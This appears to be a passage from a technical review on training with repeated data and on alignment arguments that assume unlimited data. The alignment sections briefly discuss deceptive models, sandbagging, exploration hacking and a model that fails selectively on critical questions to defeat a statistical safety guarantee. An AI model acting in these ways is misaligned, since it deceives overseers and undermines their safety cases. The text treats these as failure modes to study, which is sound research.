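For each model and batch size, Min tuned the peak learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs. For each longer run, Min started with the best settings from a shorter one, then tried half and double the learning rate and triple the weight decay. This search can miss a good combination, but it is much fairer than comparing batch sizes at one fixed learning rate. The table shows the best results for the largest model, with step counts derived from the other columns.

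| Sequences per batch | Best number of epochs | Steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The smaller models also did best with batches of 64. For the largest model, the loss was 0.147 lower with batches of 64 than with batches of 512, so the model trained with batches of 64 typically gives the correct token a probability about 16% higher. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because when Min repeated four of the settings on three different sets of 1 billion tokens, the standard deviation of the loss was at most about 0.003.

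After one epoch, the 512-sequence run has a validation loss of 4.000, against 3.397 for the 64-sequence run, because it has made only an eighth as many updates. Later its training loss falls below that of the 64-sequence run, but its validation loss stays higher and rises from 3.124 at 8 epochs to 3.198 at 12. Having made fewer updates can't explain this overfitting.

### Noise or the number of steps

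Min suggests that noise from small batches likely acts as regularization. The results for batches of 512 fit this explanation, but those for batches of 16 complicate it. Batches of 16 are noisier than batches of 64, yet the run with 16 eventually reached a lower training loss and a higher validation loss. Min attributes this to the additional steps, so even on this account noise explains only part of the results.

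With a fixed dataset, it is impossible to change the batch size alone. At equal epochs, the smaller batch takes more steps. At equal steps, the larger batch repeats the data more often. Min also made the second comparison, using batches of 512 and 1,024:

| Steps | 512 sequences | 1,024 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3,815 | 3.137 (8 epochs) | 3.128 (16 epochs) |
| 5,722 | 3.091 (12 epochs) | 3.122 (24 epochs) |

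In the longer runs, the smaller batch performs better after the same number of steps, the opposite of what Vyas and colleagues found with fresh data. The smaller batch may do better because its gradients are noisier or because each example is used half as often.

Weight decay also has a different effect at each batch size. In the usual version of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, so the effect of an update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With the selected settings, that is about 0.9 epochs for batches of 64 and 3.5 epochs for batches of 512. With the smaller batches, much of an example's effect on the weights therefore fades before the example is repeated, while with the larger batches the effects of several repetitions accumulate. Tuning the weight decay separately for each batch size reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

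A more direct test would add noise to large-batch gradients. Min tried this, but the gradients spiked and training became unstable. In Geiping and colleagues' image experiments, simple added noise also failed to reproduce the benefit of small batches, but an explicit penalty did reproduce it. Regularization by noise is a plausible explanation of Min's results, but nobody has isolated its effect.

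Changing how the data repeat gives cleaner evidence, because the batch size can stay the same. Min compared three methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The fixed method repeats the same batches in the same order every epoch. Reshuffling groups the same sequences into new batches, and repacking also joins the documents into new sequences.

| Data in each epoch | Loss at 64 | Loss at 512 | Gap |
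|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Reshuffled | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Repacked | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |

At batch size 512, the fixed and reshuffled runs both reached their lowest loss after 8 epochs, so they took the same number of steps and repeated the text equally often. Reshuffling still lowered the loss by 0.081. Variation between epochs therefore helps by itself. It helps large batches most, as one would expect if it partly replaced the regularization that small batches provide.

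Altering the text can have a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. When they replaced a random 15% of the input tokens during training, the loss reached a minimum of 3.841 at epoch 28.

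### How much a repeated token is worth

In 2023 Muennighoff and others found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. By their fitted formula, four epochs on a dataset of any size are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much text, and unlimited repetition is equivalent to one pass over about 16 times as much.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* challenges the last part. It defines the *effective reuse rate* as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass to match K epochs on the original. In linear regression with a constant learning rate, this rate is close to K when K is small and levels off as K grows. If the inputs vary appreciably in every direction, the plateau is proportional to log n for n examples, so it is 1.5 times as high for a billion examples as for a million. In language-model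 runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the point where repetition stopped helping also grew with the logarithm of the dataset size. The logarithm in the linear-regression result comes from the constant learning rate, and the paper leaves open how the plateau depends on dataset size when the learning rate decays.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth. For example, if three epochs over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 2.6 billion, the 2 billion repeated tokens replace 1.6 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8 fresh tokens. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about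 ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

They also compared repetition with fresh text at equal computation. For a model with P parameters that makes K passes over U unique tokens, the extra loss is roughly

0.0203 · [(K − 1)P/U]^1.07

in bits per byte of text. For 300 million parameters and four epochs, that is 0.018 with 1 billion unique tokens but only 0.0015 with 10 billion. The formula also explains why studies disagree about large models. On a fixed 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed close to four.

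These limits depend on the training setup. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. With tuned weight decay, Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model performed best after 8 epochs at a batch size of 512 and after 20 at a batch size of 64. Repacking and two changes to how the model stores and regularizes its token representations raised the best number of epochs to 32. At a batch size of 64, 20 epochs over 1 billion tokens matched one pass over roughly 6 to 8 billion, so heavy repetition helped, but far less than the same amount of new text would have.

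Regularization can matter even more when data are scarcer. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard weight decay, too many epochs raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, larger models outperformed smaller ones, and the best number of epochs was 8 or 16, depending on model size. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the loss of their best combination.

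The timing of repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that, with the same number of passes, repeating each portion of the text several times in a row instead of returning to it once per epoch raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Between one pass and many

When a model trains on a fixed dataset for many epochs, it sees the same accidental features every epoch, just as it would see the same wrong labels. Anything that slows the model in fitting those features, possibly including batch noise, can improve its predictions on new text. Fresh data don't repeat such features, so evidence that small batches lead to better solutions on a fixed dataset is no reason to expect the same in one-pass pretraining.

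Applying results from one-pass training to training with many passes also leads to mistakes. At the compute used by Min's best original run, two published rules based on one-pass training give batch sizes of 0.75 and 1.23 million tokens, but the best batch size Min found was 0.26 million. The change from one-pass to many-pass behavior is gradual because a second epoch is worth almost as much as fresh text, so a two-epoch run may still behave much like one with unlimited data.

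A nominally one-pass run can also contain repeats. Min notes that real training sets include natural duplicates, and that developers deliberately repeat high-quality text. If 1% of the training text consists of passages that each appear 100 times, the average number of epochs is still only 1.01. By comparison, Min's best runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model went through the whole dataset only 20 to 32 times.

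Chai and Xiong measured a milder case, in which half of the training text came from a subset repeated eight times. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, loss on new text rose by only 0.022 bits per byte for web text and 0.027 for code. They did not test whether the model could reproduce the repeated passages. A small change in average loss is therefore weak evidence that a theorem about fresh examples describes how the model treats text it has seen many times.

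## Alignment arguments that assume unlimited data or complete training

Some arguments about whether an AI system will do what its developers want also assume that the model has found the best possible solution, or that training has as much data and time as it needs. No real run meets either condition, so a valid argument of this kind can still describe a different model from the one that training produces.

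### Outer alignment

Developers may train a model on the wrong objective, or choose the right objective and still get a model that pursues something else. In *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger separates these problems by assuming flawless training. He calls an objective *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is *intent aligned*. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if the goal it appears to pursue would not lead to harm even if pursued perfectly.

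An objective that rewards making as many paperclips as possible fails this test of outer alignment, because more data cannot repair it. Deception never counts as a failure of outer alignment, because a deceptive model has to behave badly on some input eventually and so isn't optimal on every input. Hubinger instead treats it as a failure of inner alignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one developers trained it on.

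The definition therefore implies only that a model that reached the optimum of an outer-aligned objective would have acceptable goals. In Hubinger's scheme, a real model is safe only if it has also learned a goal compatible with the objective and pursues that goal competently on unfamiliar inputs. Finite data, finite steps and early stopping can affect both. Hubinger doesn't expect practical training to reach the optimum. He cares about the optimum because developers will keep optimizing harder, and an objective that is safe at its optimum is less likely to become harmful as they do.

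Commenters have disputed the meaning of "infinite data". In a footnote, Hubinger explains that he wants the model to have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. One commenter objected that a model only ever encounters finitely many inputs, so memorizing the right answers to them would be enough, and assumed that Hubinger must mean every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this condition is stronger than he needs and harder to define, because it depends on what might have happened. He requires the best answer only on inputs that the model actually receives at some point. Another commenter objected that a memorizing model would still score perfectly without seeming intent aligned, and that if it isn't intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

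Hubinger's reply answers the simplest version of the objection. A model that has memorized a million training examples and answers at random elsewhere fails his condition as soon as it gets one deployment input wrong. A lookup table could pass only if it also contained the right answer to every deployment input, and then it would never do anything wrong in practice. But nobody can check this condition when training ends, because it depends on future inputs. The condition also differs from the infinite-data limit in the theorems of earlier sections, which means unlimited samples from the training distribution.

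The difference matters most for rare inputs. If one kind of input makes up a millionth of the training distribution, a dataset of a million examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Getting every such input wrong raises the average error rate by only one in a million, so it hardly affects training. But if these inputs make up 1% of deployment, a model that gets them all wrong fails on one request in a hundred. Unlimited training data would fix this only if training also ran to the optimum, and it would not help with inputs that never occur in the training distribution. Reaching the optimum can also do harm. The transformers that solved regression tasks far outside their training range could do so only because they had not reached it.

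For reinforcement learning, Hubinger asks for the best policy in the environment the model actually experiences. He concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down.

### Asymptotic guarantees

The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wants to use asymptotic guarantees as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a proof that a system will meet some specification if training gets enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. The team chose this approach because tests of current models may be too weak as evidence, while full formal verification may be too hard. It plans to combine the proofs with evidence that training converges, evaluations of the model's behavior and studies of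 its internals.

The team's main example is *debate*, a training game that a system is supposed to win by giving honest and accurate answers. A proof that honesty wins assumes the system plays well, so the safety case also needs evidence that training gets close to the winning strategy. The team gives several reasons why it might not. For example, a capable model could deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*) or avoid trying the behavior that training would reward (*exploration hacking*).

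The rules of the game can also prevent convergence. In some forms of debate, honesty can be intractably harder than deception, because a dishonest debater can present a long argument whose flaw is too hard to find. The team says that because of this *obfuscated arguments problem*, debate will in theory not converge to approximate honesty. It was developing a new version of the game, prover-estimator debate, to correct this. Convergence can also fail without any deception. For example, the natural policy gradient with sampled answers can settle on the worse of two answers.

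Even if training converges, standard learning theory usually guarantees success on only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and it treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed over the data. For safety, however, the worst case is a capable model that controls which cases it fails on.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the system answers 10,000 questions, 10 of them critical. If failures are random, the chance that at least one critical answer is wrong is about 1%. A model that fails selectively can get all 10 wrong and still meet the guarantee. Ruling out even one such failure would require ε below 0.0001. If the number of examples grows like 1/ε², as in the theorem of Sekhari and colleagues, this tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data.

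Failures can be concentrated on the critical questions even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the logistic-regression result described earlier, training learns rare classes last, so a run that stops early makes most of its errors on rare inputs. If the critical questions are also unusual, the 1% figure is too optimistic.

The team treats the search for inputs that trigger bad behavior as a separate problem, so that researchers working on debate can assume it is solved. A member of the team proposed a similar worst-case treatment for the mistakes of human judges. Judges would be wrong on some unknown fraction of questions instead of at random, and the game would report uncertainty whenever a bad choice of those questions could flip the answer. The team member acknowledges that this is still a large assumption about people, though it is weaker than assuming unbiased errors.

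When the team set out this plan, it thought it was far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees. For now, researchers can use the debate argument mainly to identify what they still have to prove.

### SGD and Bayesian learning

*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning with a large amount of data. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over parameters and reweights it according to how well each setting explains the data. The result is called the *posterior*. Near a solution, the volume of parameters whose loss is within δ of the minimum shrinks like δ^λ as δ goes to zero, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. With n examples, the posterior probability near a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to

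e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

Among solutions with the same loss, Bayesian learning increasingly favors the one with the smallest λ. In the theory, this solution also generalizes best.

If SGD had the same preference, researchers could use the geometry of the loss alone to predict which solution training selects. The UK team lists singular learning theory among the methods that might contribute to a safety case. But *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to have this preference, so any case that relies on it needs evidence for it.

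Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. They trained a network a million times to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, each time from a new random start. They stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors and recorded how the network labeled 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs. The same labelings dominated a million samples from the Bayesian posterior, which the researchers approximated with an infinitely wide network. For these common labelings, the probabilities under SGD and under the posterior typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples.

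They found similar agreement with other datasets, architectures and optimizers. They conclude that trained networks generalize mainly because of how they map parameters to functions, not because of a special property of SGD.

Mingard and colleagues also sampled from an approximation to gradient flow on an infinitely wide network. In this experiment, the approximation described SGD less well than Bayesian sampling did. Its labelings covered 65.8% of the SGD runs, compared with 97.7% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitely small steps may explain the lower coverage, but they didn't test this.

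The resemblance is limited because test error depends on batch size and learning rate, which don't affect the posterior. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches generalized better.

The agreement mostly disappeared when they randomized 20% of the training labels. Labelings that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Bayesian learning is therefore a poor guide to training on a fixed dataset with many wrong labels.

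The method also provides almost no evidence about rare inputs. An input that occurs once in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing among 100 test images, and doubling the test set would require roughly squaring the number of training runs.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, study what happens later in training. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where obstacles slow the spread of the parameters. They derive that if SGD reaches a local steady state, its distribution is a tempered version of the posterior, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. They tested this on small networks trained on a toy dataset, sorting the solutions into clusters. The distributions of SGD and Bayesian solutions across these clusters differed before tempering but almost matched after it.

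However, they chose the amount of tempering by checking how well each value fit the SGD results, so the close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They also found the slow spread of parameters in language models with up to 33 million parameters, but this doesn't test the match with the posterior. They assume large batches and say the theory is incomplete for Adam. Label noise may also prevent a steady state from existing.

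Bayesian learning and SGD can reach different solutions even in a one-parameter model. Suppose the model's output is (w − 1)³(w + 1)²x and the labels are pure noise, so the best output is zero. The solutions w = 1 and w = −1 are equally good, with learning coefficients of 1/6 and 1/4. The posterior odds in favor of w = 1 grow like n^(1/12), so the posterior eventually concentrates there, although doubling the odds takes 4,096 times as much data. SGD with small steps that starts close to w = −1 almost certainly stays there, however much data it uses. This is because every sampled gradient contains the derivative of (w − 1)³(w + 1)², which is zero at w = −1, so the gradient noise shrinks to zero as w approaches that point.

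Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that singular learning theory often fails to describe even Bayesian learning in realistic networks. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, and in the worst case it requires a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. It also requires exactly flat directions in the loss, but a slight mismatch between what the network can represent and the true target usually removes the singularity.

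One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a useful answer when many of the target's singular values are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In real networks, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 100th value is still 16% of the first and the 1,000th is 6%, so there is no gap. He reports that the theory then gets even the growth rate of the main quantity wrong, though he only sketches the calculation. He still values the field's measurements, such as estimates of λ, but doesn't think singularities explain them.

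### Preference training with flipped labels

*Preference training* adjusts a language model using pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive gradient-flow equations for several such methods and test them on language models. For DPO (direct preference optimization), a widely used method, let Δ be the *margin*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one, relative to the starting model. With one pair of answers and correct labels,

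dΔ/dt = β/(1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a setting of the method. The right-hand side is always positive, so the margin grows without limit, though more and more slowly. If a fraction q of the labels is flipped, averaging over correct and flipped labels gives

dΔ/dt = β[(1 − q) − 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))]

Growth now stops at

Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − q)/q)

where the confidence implied by the margin equals the share of correct labels. Averaging in this way assumes a large number of examples. On a small dataset, a model could in principle fit each flipped pair separately, and the limit on the margin would disappear.

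Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 mathematics problems with β = 0.1. With 5% of labels flipped, the formula gives a margin of 29, but they measured 114. They attribute the gap largely to interference between examples that share parameters. To correct for it, they replace β with β/4.4, which they fitted to the clean-data run and kept for the noisy ones. The table shows the formula's predictions with this value.

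| Flipped labels | Predicted margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 61 | 64 |

The errors are about 14%, less than 1%, and 5%, and Xu and colleagues report an overall error of 8%. This is a real test because they didn't refit the constant to the noisy data.

The constant is less dependable. In four clean runs that differed only in random seed, the margin after 1,000 steps was 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. A constant fitted to a different run might have given quite different predictions, and the lowest of these margins is not far above the 114 measured with 5% flipped labels.

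The constant also changes with the data. At full scale the fitted value was β/1.9, and Xu and colleagues cannot yet predict it. They also ran a sweep with 60,000 pairs and a related method that has a similar limit built into its loss. The margins there were 21 to 36 times the formula's values. They attribute this to a smaller effective β on the larger dataset, but the effective β had increased between 500 problems and full scale.

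For IPO, a method with a squared penalty, the theory predicts a margin of 1/(2τ) on clean data, where τ is again a setting. The average error was 33% across five values of τ. At the largest τ, the predicted margin was 2.5 and the measured margin was 4.9.

The qualitative prediction for DPO has better support. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the final margin from 465 to 44 on a large set of mathematics problems, from 257 to 41 on easier ones and from 160 to 46 on programming tasks. The margins differ almost threefold with clean labels but are nearly equal with noisy ones, as one would expect if the noise limits the margin.

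Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't analyze minibatch noise, although their batches contained only four pairs. They trained a small set of added weights with Adam and claim that the equations predict whether margins are bounded, not how fast they change. They also warn against treating the margin as a measure of quality. The margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the probability moves to other answers. On competition problems, its correlation with accuracy was only about 0.13.

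### The case for idealized theory

Simon and colleagues defend the use of idealized settings by comparing deep learning with physics. Physicists build intuition from solvable cases such as the hydrogen atom and take limits to simplify systems with many parts. Simon and colleagues call the corresponding theory of training *learning mechanics*. They want it to predict average behavior accurately instead of bounding the worst case, and to make claims that can be tested with simple experiments. Deep learning suits this approach because researchers can record every weight and gradient and repeat runs freely.

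They also want the theory's limits to be explicit, and they expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. On safety, they argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter.

This is a good argument for using limits to generate predictions. The preference equations, for example, came from gradient flow, and experiments showed which parts of them to trust. But the argument doesn't justify treating the limit as a guarantee, because a theory can predict average loss almost perfectly and still miss a failure on one input in 10,000.

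### Checks for a theorem

A reader can test whether a theorem about an idealized run applies to a real model by asking a few questions:

- Which quantities go to infinity or zero, and in what order? It helps to put in the numbers of the real run. Singular learning theory holds the parameters fixed while the data grow without limit, whereas a language model may train on only 20 tokens per parameter.
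- Does every update use fresh data? If not, the number of repeats matters, including duplicates that the average number of epochs conceals.
- How does the theorem treat step size and stopping time? The reader can compare the sharpness with 2/η, and the training time that the theorem needs with the length of the real run.
- Does it bound the average loss or the behavior on rare inputs? Testing has a similar limit: 30,000 random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000 on inputs like those tested.
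- Does the prediction survive a change of step size, batch size, dataset size or seed without new fitted constants? The margin formula survived a change in the noise level, but its constant had to change with the dataset.
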